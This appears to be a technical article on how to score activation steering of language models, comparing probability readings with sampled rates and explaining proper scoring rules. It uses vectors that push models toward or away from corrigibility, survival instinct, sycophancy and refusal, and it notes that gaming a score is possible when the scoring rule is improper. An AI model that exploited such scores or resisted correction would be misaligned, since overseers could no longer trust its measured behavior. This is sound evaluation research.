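# Scoring Behavior Steering: Probability Shifts and Sampled Outputs

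## Steering a language model and the two ways to score it

Steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. Most commonly, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally before producing each word. A vector may make the model agree with its users more often, for example, or refuse more requests. Researchers can score whether the steering worked in two ways. A probability reading uses the probabilities the model gives to chosen words or answers, so it needs no generated text. A sampled rate is the share of many generated outputs that show the behavior, as judged by a grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model.

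### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a vector at its last layer and multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This yields one real number per token, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

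The number $t$ is the temperature, and $t = 1$ gives the model's own probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At $t = 1$, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it.

Producing text from these probabilities also requires a rule for choosing each token. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) reports a real distribution that shows how the common rules differ. The prompt offers a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year, and ends with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The second column below gives the unsteered model's probabilities for the next token, and the other columns are calculated from it.

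| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| option | 0.387 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| latter | 0.307 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| wait | 0.139 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| better | 0.050 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| all others | 0.117 | 0 | under 0.01 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, which is the same as squaring each probability and rescaling. This shifts probability toward the likelier tokens but leaves every token possible. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold $p$, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, "option" and "latter" remain here, because "option" alone falls short and the two together pass it. With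 a threshold of 0.3, only "option" would remain, and sampling would give the same token as greedy decoding.

These decoding settings exist because the plainer choices produce bad text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that searching for the most probable continuation made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeat itself endlessly. Sampling from the model's full distribution produced incoherent text, which the paper attributed to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often. It proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. Users therefore usually read text drawn from a modified version of the model's probabilities, and a score based on that text also depends on the decoding settings.

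### Contrastive Activation Addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the main example of a steering method here. Many later papers cite the paper as Rimsky et al., 2024, using the first author's earlier surname. CAA acts on the residual stream, a vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token.

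The method starts from two-choice questions in which one answer shows the behavior and the other shows its opposite. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A consents and answer B does not. The researchers make two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the matching answer and one in the other letter. They run the model on both and record the activations at the position of the letter. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the mean difference over the whole dataset $D$:

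$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[ a_L(q, c^+) - a_L(q, c^-) \right]$$

Here $a_L(q, c^+)$ is the activation at layer $L$ for question $q$ followed by the matching letter $c^+$, and $c^-$ is the other letter. The two copies differ in a single token, so subtracting their activations removes most of the effect of the question's topic. Averaging over many pairs (290 for corrigibility and 1,000 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear) then reduces the noise from individual pairs.

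To steer, the researchers add the vector at the same layer to every token position after the user's prompt:

$$h_L \rightarrow h_L + \lambda v_L$$

The steering strength $\lambda$ sets the size and direction of the push, and a negative value pushes away from the behavior. All later layers work on the altered activations, so the final vector, the logits and the probabilities all change. Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that running the model on the same prompt with and without the steering vector gives two complete next-token distributions, which can be compared without sampling any tokens.

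Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for using the mean difference. If closeness is measured by squared distance, it is the single vector that, when added to the activations of the non-matching answers, brings them closest on average to those of the matching answers. This holds for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the average squared error. The theorem only covers distances between activations, so the effect of adding the vector on the model's text still has to be measured.

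Fine-tuning (further training of the weights), knowledge editing (rewriting particular facts stored in them) and prompting raise the same scoring question, since each changes the model's distribution over outputs. The question has been prominent in work on unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that unlearning appeared successful in tests with greedy decoding but not in tests of the whole output distribution. *Leak@k* (2025) reported that most unlearning evaluations still relied on greedy decoding.

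### Two scores of one distribution

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, under given decoding settings, answers prompt $x$ with the complete output $y$. Let $g(y)$ be the grader's verdict: 1 if the output shows the behavior, 0 if it does not. The sampled rate is then

$$R(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, g(y)$$

where the sum runs over every output the model could write. Nobody can carry out this sum for free text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about $10^{179}$ different texts of 40 tokens. So the researcher draws $n$ outputs, grades them, and takes the share of positive verdicts as an estimate of $R$. If the grader gives marks instead of verdicts, the same formula yields the average mark.

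A probability reading computes the exact probabilities of a few chosen outputs, often a single token each. It matches the sampled rate, apart from sampling noise, in the special case where the model must answer with one letter, the temperature is 1 with no truncation, and the grader counts the letter A as the behavior. Both then measure the probability of A, so sampling is unnecessary. When the model writes freely, the letters make up little or none of what it might write. Both scores still describe the model's output distribution, but the probability reading is exact only for the few chosen outputs, while sampling covers the full range with some error.

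If a behavior's true rate is 50 percent, an estimate from 200 independent outputs has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and one from 50 outputs has a standard error of 7. Rare behaviors are even harder to measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behavior's probability is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of outputs sampled, the sample average is almost always zero, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller.

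The car question shows that a single output can hide a large change in next-token probabilities. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward myopia, a preference for immediate reward, but it still wrote that it would choose the latter option and wait a year, so the output showed no effect of steering. After steering, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, followed by "shorter" at 0.10 and "short" at 0.06. The three words that point to the quick reward had a combined probability of about 0.56, and none of them had been among the ten most likely tokens before steering. Pres and colleagues conclude that the model's answer could depend on the random seed.

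Decoding settings make the difference larger. At temperature 1 without truncation, more than half of the continuations would begin with a short-term word. Under top-p 0.3, only the most likely token remains, so the choice between "latter" and "immediate" depends on a difference too small to show at two decimal places. A probability reading from the softmax at temperature 1 would be the same in both cases. A sampled rate therefore means little without its decoding settings, and a researcher who compares it with a probability reading must check that both refer to the same distribution.

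### How the early papers kept score

The first experiments of this kind on language models scored steering by counting words. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector by contrasting two prompts, the word "weddings" and a blank, and added it to GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For each layer they tested, they generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said", each 40 tokens long, and looked for nine words such as "bride", "marry" and "honeymoon". At the best layer, more than 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without steering. In the terms used above, this is a sampled rate with a word list as the grader.

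Turner and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.3 and a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. With top-p this low, the model can only choose the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of 0.3 or more, so the 90 percent covers a narrow range of what the steered model could have written. They later thought the threshold unusual and asked an outside researcher, who did not know their values, to find good settings for the unsteered model. When they reran their qualitative examples with those settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.5), the effects held.

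The same paper also reports probabilities. On ordinary web text, the tokens whose log-probability rose most under steering were mainly about weddings. Steering also improved the model's predictions of wedding-related sentences and hardly changed its predictions of other sentences. So researchers used both kinds of score from the start, but they measured probabilities on text written by people and counted words in text written by the model.

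A word list works for weddings because the topic has its own vocabulary. For behaviors that lack one, such as corrigibility, Panickssery and colleagues used two other scores. For the probability score, they gave the model 50 held-out two-choice questions and averaged the probability of the letter that matched the behavior. For the open-ended score, they removed the answer options and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each free-form answer showed the behavior. The paper gives the rating scale as 1 to 10, but the instructions to GPT-4 use 0 to 10, and several published averages are below 1. For survival instinct, the instructions give the top rating to an answer that accepts being shut down, so a higher rating means a weaker survival instinct.

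In Llama 2 7B Chat, the average probability of the letter for the corrigible answer was 0.64 without steering, 0.91 when steered at layer 13 with strength +1, and 0.20 with strength −1. GPT-4's average ratings of the model's free-form answers under the same three conditions were 2.82, 4.70 and 2.30. Both scores moved in the intended direction, but the sizes of the changes are hard to compare because one score is a probability and the other is an average rating. Fine-tuning the model on the corrigible answers raised the letter probability to 0.93, slightly above the 0.91 from steering, and the rating to 6.49.

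Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths +1 and −1 and kept the one with the largest effect on the held-out questions. This is a weakness because using the probability score both to help select the intervention and to measure its effect tends to inflate the result.

Later work keeps both scores but changes the details. Im and Li reuse both. Braun, following Tan and colleagues, replaces the letter's probability with the difference between the two letters' logits. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales the probabilities of the two answers to sum to 1, chooses the layer and strength on separate data before using the test questions, and runs an open-ended check afterwards. *TRACESTEER* (2026), which uses steering to reduce false statements, scores provided answers by their log-likelihood and has a language model judge the free text.

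*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that the two scores can disagree. With the published CAA vector for refusal, the model chose the letter of the refusing answer much more readily but refused no more often in free text. A researcher who took only one of these measurements would have reported success or failure depending on which one they took. Reporting both scores does not settle which one shows whether the behavior changed.

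## What scoring rules reward, and when they apply to steering

Researchers choosing between scores need to know what each one rewards. Statisticians have worked this out for probability forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance of rain, in the theory of scoring rules. A model's probabilities resemble such forecasts, but steering produces no outcome, like rain or no rain, to check them against. The researcher must decide what to compare them with, and the meaning of a good score depends on that decision.

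### Proper and improper scores

The theory of scoring rules began with a problem in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, noted that forecasters who knew the scoring formula could raise their scores by "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier looked for a formula that gave them no reason to do this.

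Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. Suppose that exactly one of $m$ outcomes will occur, and that a forecaster gives them the probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_m)$. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number $S(p, i)$ to the forecast $p$ when outcome $i$ occurs. If the outcomes in fact follow the distribution $q$, the forecaster's expected score is

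$$S(p, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\, S(p, i)$$

The rule is proper if $S(q, q) \geq S(p, q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes $q$ gets the best expected score only by reporting $q$. This definition treats scores as rewards. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that most recent papers treat them as penalties and reverse the inequality, so a reader has to check the sign before comparing published scores.

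Three rules matter for steering. For an event with forecast probability $p$, they are:

| Score | If the event occurs | If it does not | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $\ln p$ | $\ln(1-p)$ | higher |
| Brier | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ | lower |
| Linear | $p$ | $1-p$ | higher |

The log score goes back to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society that suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value in the table. The linear score, the simplest of the three, is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery discuss it because it is intuitively appealing but improper.

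A numerical example shows why. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7. The table gives the expected score for four possible reports.

| Reported probability | Linear (higher is better) | Log (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.30 |

The expected linear score is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which increases with $p$, so the best report is 1. An honest forecaster scores 0.58 on average, and one who claims certainty scores 0.70. The honest forecaster does better under the other two scores. The expected Brier score is $(p - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at 0.7. Under the log score, the expected penalty for claiming certainty is infinite, because on 30 percent of days the forecaster has given a probability of zero to what happens.

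*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that under the linear score, the best report is 1 whenever the true probability is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. At exactly one half, all reports have the same expected score.

Gneiting and Raftery explain propriety through a theorem of McCarthy and Savage that has a simple geometric form for yes/no events. We reverse the sign of the Brier score, so that higher is better for all three rules, and plot an honest forecaster's expected score against the true probability $q$. For a strictly proper rule, this curve bends upward. A forecaster who always reports the same $p$ has an expected score that is a straight line in $q$. The line touches the curve at $q = p$ and lies below it everywhere else, so honesty always does at least as well. Under the linear score, the expected score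 for honest forecasts is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which also bends upward, but the line for a fixed report generally crosses the curve. For example, a constant report of 1 has an expected score of $q$, which lies above the curve for every $q$ between 0.5 and 1.

### Why the log score needs only one probability

The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With more than two possible outcomes, Brier's original formula also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over the others. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and A occurs. A forecaster who gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and another who gave 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 both receive a log score of $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, but their Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.375.

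Statisticians call a rule local if it uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred. The log score and the linear score are both local, but only the log score is also proper. If the rule is $s(p_i)$, the expected score is $\sum_i q_i\, s(p_i)$. For the rule to be proper, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another at the honest forecast must not raise the expected score. This requires $q_i\, s'(q_i)$ to have the same value for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, this can hold for all distributions only if $s'(x) = a/x$ for some constant $a$, which makes $s$ a logarithm. For the linear score, $s'(x) = 1$, so shifting probability toward the most likely outcome always raises the expected score. With two outcomes, locality doesn't restrict the choice of rule, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. Gneiting and Raftery credit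 the theorem about the log score to Bernardo, and Waghmare and Ziegel give a short derivation.

In educational testing, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for scoring systems under which students maximize their expected score only by honestly marking how probable they think each answer is. They treated questions that list the possible answers separately from questions where the student must supply them, and found that the second kind needed a modified rule. Forced choice and open-ended generation differ in the same way.

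For free text, locality determines whether a score can be computed. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, observe that the Brier score of a whole text requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible. The log score requires only the probability of the text that occurred. To train models with the Brier score, Shao and colleagues applied it separately at each token position, where the only possible outcomes are the tokens in the vocabulary. A researcher who wants a Brier score for steering can do the same, or can first group the texts into a few outcomes, such as "refuses" and "complies".

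### A designated answer as the outcome

In steering experiments, researchers usually designate one answer to each question as the one that shows the behavior, and they score the steered model as if that answer had occurred. The "true" distribution then puts probability 1 on that answer. If the steered model gives it probability $p$, the linear score is $p$, the log score is $\ln p$ and the Brier score is $(1-p)^2$. All three are best at $p = 1$, even the linear score, which is improper. Propriety therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them, and the useful difference is how much each score changes as $p$ moves toward 1.

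| Change in the answer's probability | Linear gain | Log gain | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The linear score counts every percentage point equally. The log score counts ratios, so doubling a tiny probability raises it 35 times as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.51. The Brier score falls fastest when the probability is far from 1 and barely changes near 1, but its improvement at the low end is at most about twice that of the linear score. A steering vector that makes an almost impossible answer merely unlikely can therefore show a large gain on the log score and almost none on the linear score. Log-odds, another common scale, behave differently from all three near 1.

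Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that any proper score for a yes/no event amounts to a weighted total of losses over many simple decisions, each with its own probability threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives very large weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. If someone should take precautions once an event has a 1 percent chance, missing the event is 99 times as bad for them as a false alarm. The log score suits steering meant to affect a behavior whose harm is on that scale, because it gives small probabilities so much weight. If the question is how often users will see the behavior, the log score exaggerates changes that few of them would notice.

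The letter score that Panickssery and colleagues used for contrastive activation addition is the mean linear score, with the matching letter as the designated outcome. Nobody can convert their published averages into log or Brier scores, because those scores depend on how the probabilities vary from question to question.

Using the linear score this way is reasonable because, in a forced choice at temperature 1, it equals the expected share of matching answers. The log and Brier scores have no such direct interpretation.

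However, an average of probabilities can hide harm on some of the questions. Suppose the unsteered model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.50 on each of ten questions. One vector raises all ten to 0.70. Another raises seven to 0.99 and lowers three to 0.02. The mean linear score is 0.70 in both cases. The mean log score starts at −0.69 and improves to −0.36 with the first vector, but worsens to −1.18 with the second. The Brier score also improves with the first vector, from 0.25 to 0.09, and worsens with the second, to 0.29. Reporting the log or Brier score beside the mean probability, or plotting each question separately, would show the three reversals.

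Some researchers reduce the probabilities further and count a question as a success whenever the designated answer is more likely than the alternative. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, do this for two-choice questions, after averaging the probabilities over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for a letter. Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding rule the zero-one score. It is proper but not strictly proper, since every forecast with the same top answer gets the same score. The count therefore changes when the designated answer's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but not when it rises from 0.51 to 0.99. The count matches greedy decoding, but it is a poor guide to what a user would see at temperature 1.

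### A desired distribution as the outcome

A designated answer makes sense only if the developer wants that answer every time, which is often not the case. A model that simulates survey respondents should vary its answers as the respondents do, and a developer might want a model to raise a certain objection in only some conversations. The target is then a rate or a distribution, and the outcomes are draws from it.

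If the desired rate is 30 percent and the steered model shows the behavior with probability $p$, the expected linear score is $0.3p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$. This score is 0.58 at the desired rate but rises to its maximum of 0.70 at $p = 0$, so a researcher who tunes the steering strength to maximize it will remove the behavior altogether. The expected Brier score, $(p-0.3)^2 + 0.21$, is lowest at $p = 0.3$, and the expected log score is also best there, because both scoring rules are proper.

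With contrastive activation addition, the average corrigibility probabilities were 0.20, 0.64 and 0.91 at strengths −1, 0 and +1. Suppose these averages held for every question and a developer wanted a rate of 70 percent. Strength +1 would get the best linear score, even though it overshoots the target by 21 percentage points. The unsteered model, only 6 points below the target, would get the best Brier and log scores.

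A developer who sets a desired rate also needs to specify where it applies. A model can reach 30 percent overall by showing the behavior with probability 0.3 on every prompt, or by always showing it on 30 percent of the prompts and never on the rest. If the developer wants 30 percent on each prompt, the expected Brier score distinguishes the two cases, at 0.21 for the first and 0.42 for the second.

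Reward-based training has the same weakness as the linear score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the model's probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dierking and colleagues give the resulting optimum, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers start at equal probability and have rewards of 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because 30% of annotators preferred one and 70% preferred the other. The less popular answer has a probability of 0.40 at $\beta = 1$, 0.12 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.02 at $\beta = 10$. Some value of $\beta$ would give exactly 0.30, but the objective provides no basis for choosing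 it.

Dierking and colleagues tested the effects of such pressure by training models from three families toward one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, which maximizes the log score of a designated answer, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Further training made it harder to get the opposite view, even with explicit instructions. They propose prescribing how often each perspective should appear, then maximizing reward while keeping the model close to that distribution. A language model classifies the perspective of each free-text answer, so the target applies to sampled outputs. In their experiments, this moved answers on one value dimension closer to the prescribed distribution while reward on another dimension rose.

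#### Measuring the distance to a target

When the desired distribution is known, the researcher can skip the random draws and measure the model's distance from it directly. The Brier score then becomes the squared distance $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$, and the log score becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i / p_i)$. Both are zero only when the model matches the target.

Work on survey answers often uses absolute differences instead. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) steers models by prompt, asking them to answer as a Democrat or as a typical respondent from Mongolia, in a format based on earlier work by Meister and colleagues. With no steering, the prompt omits the group. For $n$ ordered options, the paper scores the match between the model's distribution and the group's real one as

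$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left| \sum_{j \leq k} p_j - \sum_{j \leq k} q_j \right|$$

The inner sums are cumulative, so the score depends on how far apart the options are. On a five-point scale, if every respondent chose option 1, a model that always chooses option 2 scores 0.75 and one that always chooses option 5 scores 0.

With only two options, the formula reduces to $1 - |p - q|$, which is highest when $p$ equals the group's rate $q$. Absolute differences are misleading, however, when they are taken against single answers. If a researcher computes $1 - |p - x|$ for each respondent, with $x$ equal to 1 or 0, and then averages, the result is the linear score, and the best $p$ is again 0 or 1. Squared differences do not have this problem, because averaging $(p-x)^2$ over respondents gives $(p-q)^2$ plus a constant that does not depend on $p$.

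Questions with many possible answers show even more clearly that the linear score rewards always giving the most common answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses a dataset of 8,714 question-answer pairs from the game show Family Feud, in which contestants guess what the public said. For one question, 49 of 100 respondents answered magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. A model that matched these shares would have an expected linear score of about 0.43. A model that always answered magazines would score 0.49, although it would misrepresent half of the respondents.

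Two strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this persists with unlimited data. For example, when the desired rate is 30 percent, one vector might yield a rate of 5 percent and another 56 percent. Their squared distances from the desired rate are 0.063 and 0.068, so the Brier score slightly favors the first. The Kullback–Leibler divergences are 0.32 and 0.14, so the log score, which penalizes the near-disappearance of a wanted behavior more heavily, clearly favors the second.

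The log and Brier scores differ most on rare outcomes. In an example from Shao and colleagues with 100 labels, the desired distribution puts 0.901 on one label and 0.001 on each of the others. A model that puts all its probability on the main label gets a log score of minus infinity. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, the same model gets 0.802, close to the 0.812 for a perfect match. The Brier score would therefore be of little use to a researcher who wants a behavior to stay possible but rare.

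#### Getting a model to match

The scores matter because models are often far from the distribution they are asked for. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to simulate a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. It could usually describe the distribution it was supposed to follow, so misunderstanding the request was not the problem. Larger untrained models did no better. The best method that changed only the prompt or the decoding removed 19 percent of the error.

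Arabi and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depends on how often each outcome has already appeared. They sample a group of outputs for one prompt and give each output the reward $2(q - \hat{p})$, where $q$ is the target probability of its outcome and $\hat{p}$ is that outcome's share among the other outputs in the group. If the target for a behavior is 30 percent and its current share is 50 percent, an output that shows the behavior receives about −0.4, and an output without it receives about +0.4. Both rewards shrink to zero as the share approaches 30 percent, whereas a fixed reward for the behavior would keep making it more likely. They prove that, apart from a small correction, this training reduces $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$, the distance that corresponds to the Brier score. After training, the probability of heads was 0.041. This was still eight times too high, but the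 squared error was only 0.0013, because the Brier score is not very sensitive to relative errors in small probabilities.

Even a model that matches the target perfectly will show some distance from it in a finite sample. If the model's true rate and the target are both 30 percent, the rate measured from 50 outputs will be off by about 5 percentage points on average. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the distance expected from a perfectly matched model before they report an error. Without this correction, a vector evaluated on fewer samples looks worse than an equally good one evaluated on more.

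Ordinary chat training tends to move a model's answer distribution further from the target. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) described a setting in the prompt and measured the distance between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than their pretrained versions on every task. The paper's training method improved on the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The paper also reports the total probability on valid answers, because a model can have the right proportions among those answers and still put most of its probability on invalid ones.

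These studies steer with prompts or further training. The same scoring would apply to a steering vector, but the researcher can adjust only one number, the steering strength. That may be enough to reach a desired rate for a yes/no behavior on one prompt, but it isn't guaranteed to match the desired rates for several answers at once or to reach the desired rate on every prompt.

### The steered model's own outputs as the outcome

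A researcher can also take a probability reading from the steered model, sample outputs from the same model, grade them, and score the reading as a forecast of the grades. A strictly proper score is then best when the reading equals the sampled rate. This is a legitimate forecasting problem, but the score measures how well the reading predicts the grades, not whether the steering did what the researcher wanted.

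The table shows expected Brier scores in four invented cases. In the first three, the reading equals the true rate both before and after steering.

| Case | True rate, before and after | Reading, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering has no effect | 0%, 0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Steering makes the behavior common | 2%, 50% | 0.02, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.25 |
| Steering makes the behavior universal | 50%, 100% | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.25, 0 |
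| Steering moves only the reading | 20%, 20% | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.16, 0.65 |

In the first case, the score is perfect but the model never shows the behavior. In the second case, steering works well but the score gets worse, because a behavior that occurs half the time is harder to forecast than one that almost never occurs. A bad score reveals a real problem only in the last case, and that problem is in the reading. One example is the published refusal vector that raised the probability of the refusing letter without making refusals more common in free text. Decomposing the Brier score can distinguish errors in the reading from outcomes that are hard to predict.

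Scoring the reading against sampled outcomes is circular if both come from the same answer letters. In a forced choice between A and B at temperature 1, A is sampled with probability $p$, so a reading of $p$ for A cannot be wrong. The expected linear score is then $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, the chance that two independent answers agree. This score rises whenever steering moves $p$ further from 0.5, even toward the unwanted answer. Changing the decoding settings removes the circularity, but the reading then no longer matches the sampling probabilities. At temperature 0.5, a letter with a probability of 0.70 appears about 84 percent of the time, so the reading is too low as a forecast even though the model is the same.

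In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. Rewarding accurate confidence alone would not encourage correct answers, because a model could earn the full reward by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. They therefore added a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports this honestly, the expected total is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

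The log score does not work in that combination. For an answer with an even chance of being correct, the expected total is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to the log score having no lower limit, so the penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. A steering score that combined a term for the behavior with a term for the accuracy of the reading could fail in the same way. Reporting the two terms separately avoids this problem.

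Damani and colleagues also found that token probabilities can be poor forecasts of a graded output. On a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a model trained only for correctness answered 63 percent of the questions correctly. Using the average probability of its answer tokens as the forecast gave a Brier score of 0.36. A constant forecast of 63 percent would have scored better, at 0.23. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it is still reasoning, so the answer tokens have a high probability by the time it writes them, whether the answer is right or wrong.

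## Reading a behavior's probability from the model

All the scores in the previous section start from a probability that the model shows the behavior. In free text, a probability reading covers only a few chosen texts that stand in for the behavior, which can be as short as one letter or as long as a full reply. The choice of text determines which changes in the model the researcher can see.

### One answer label

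A forced choice requires reading the probability of only one token. The prompt lists the answers under labels such as A and B, and the researcher takes the softmax probability of one label, over the whole vocabulary, at the point where the model would answer. Panickssery and colleagues scored contrastive activation addition (CAA) this way, and later papers follow them. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked the layers of Llama 2 7B Chat by relevance to a behavior and steered the top five. For survival instinct, the average probability of the answer matching the behavior was 0.32 at strength −1, 0.53 without steering and 0.62 at strength +1. For corrigibility, it only moved from 0.48 at strength −1 to 0.51 at strength +1.

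Without steering, their corrigibility average was 0.49, while Panickssery and colleagues had reported 0.64 for the same model. Both papers used 50 test questions. Absolute scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers describe the score the same way. It is safer to compare the changes from each paper's own unsteered model.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's probability as the total probability of all continuations that give that answer. If writing "A" commits the model to answer A, then every continuation that begins with "A" gives that answer, and a label reading includes them all in the probability of the single token. This condition can fail because a model's first token may indicate one answer and its full text another.

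The model may also begin its reply with something other than a letter. In an example from Pres and colleagues, the steered model's reply starts "(A) Yes", so its first token is probably an opening bracket. A researcher who reads the probabilities of A and B at that position would find both small, because the bracket takes most of the probability. Adding the bracket to the end of the prompt solves this, but the researcher then measures the probability of A given that the model answers in brackets, which it may never do when writing freely.

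### All spellings of a label

A model's vocabulary often contains several tokens for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space in front. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the plain form from 0.50 to 0.10 and raises that of the spaced form from 0.10 to 0.55. Measuring only the plain form shows a steep fall, even though the model has become slightly more likely to answer A. Adding the probabilities of all the forms gives the correct result, a rise from 0.60 to 0.65.

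Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, do the equivalent with logits. They told Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model, to choose 1, 2 or 3 to maximize points. Some prompts attached pleasure to choosing 2, and others attached pain to choosing 3. For each digit, they pooled the logits of the set $S$ of its single-token forms:

$$u_{\text{pooled}} = \ln \sum_{s \in S} e^{u_s}$$

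Exponentiating a logit gives a number proportional to the token's probability, so this formula adds the probabilities and converts the sum back to the logit scale. The formula still leaves out answers that begin with another word, such as "I choose 2".

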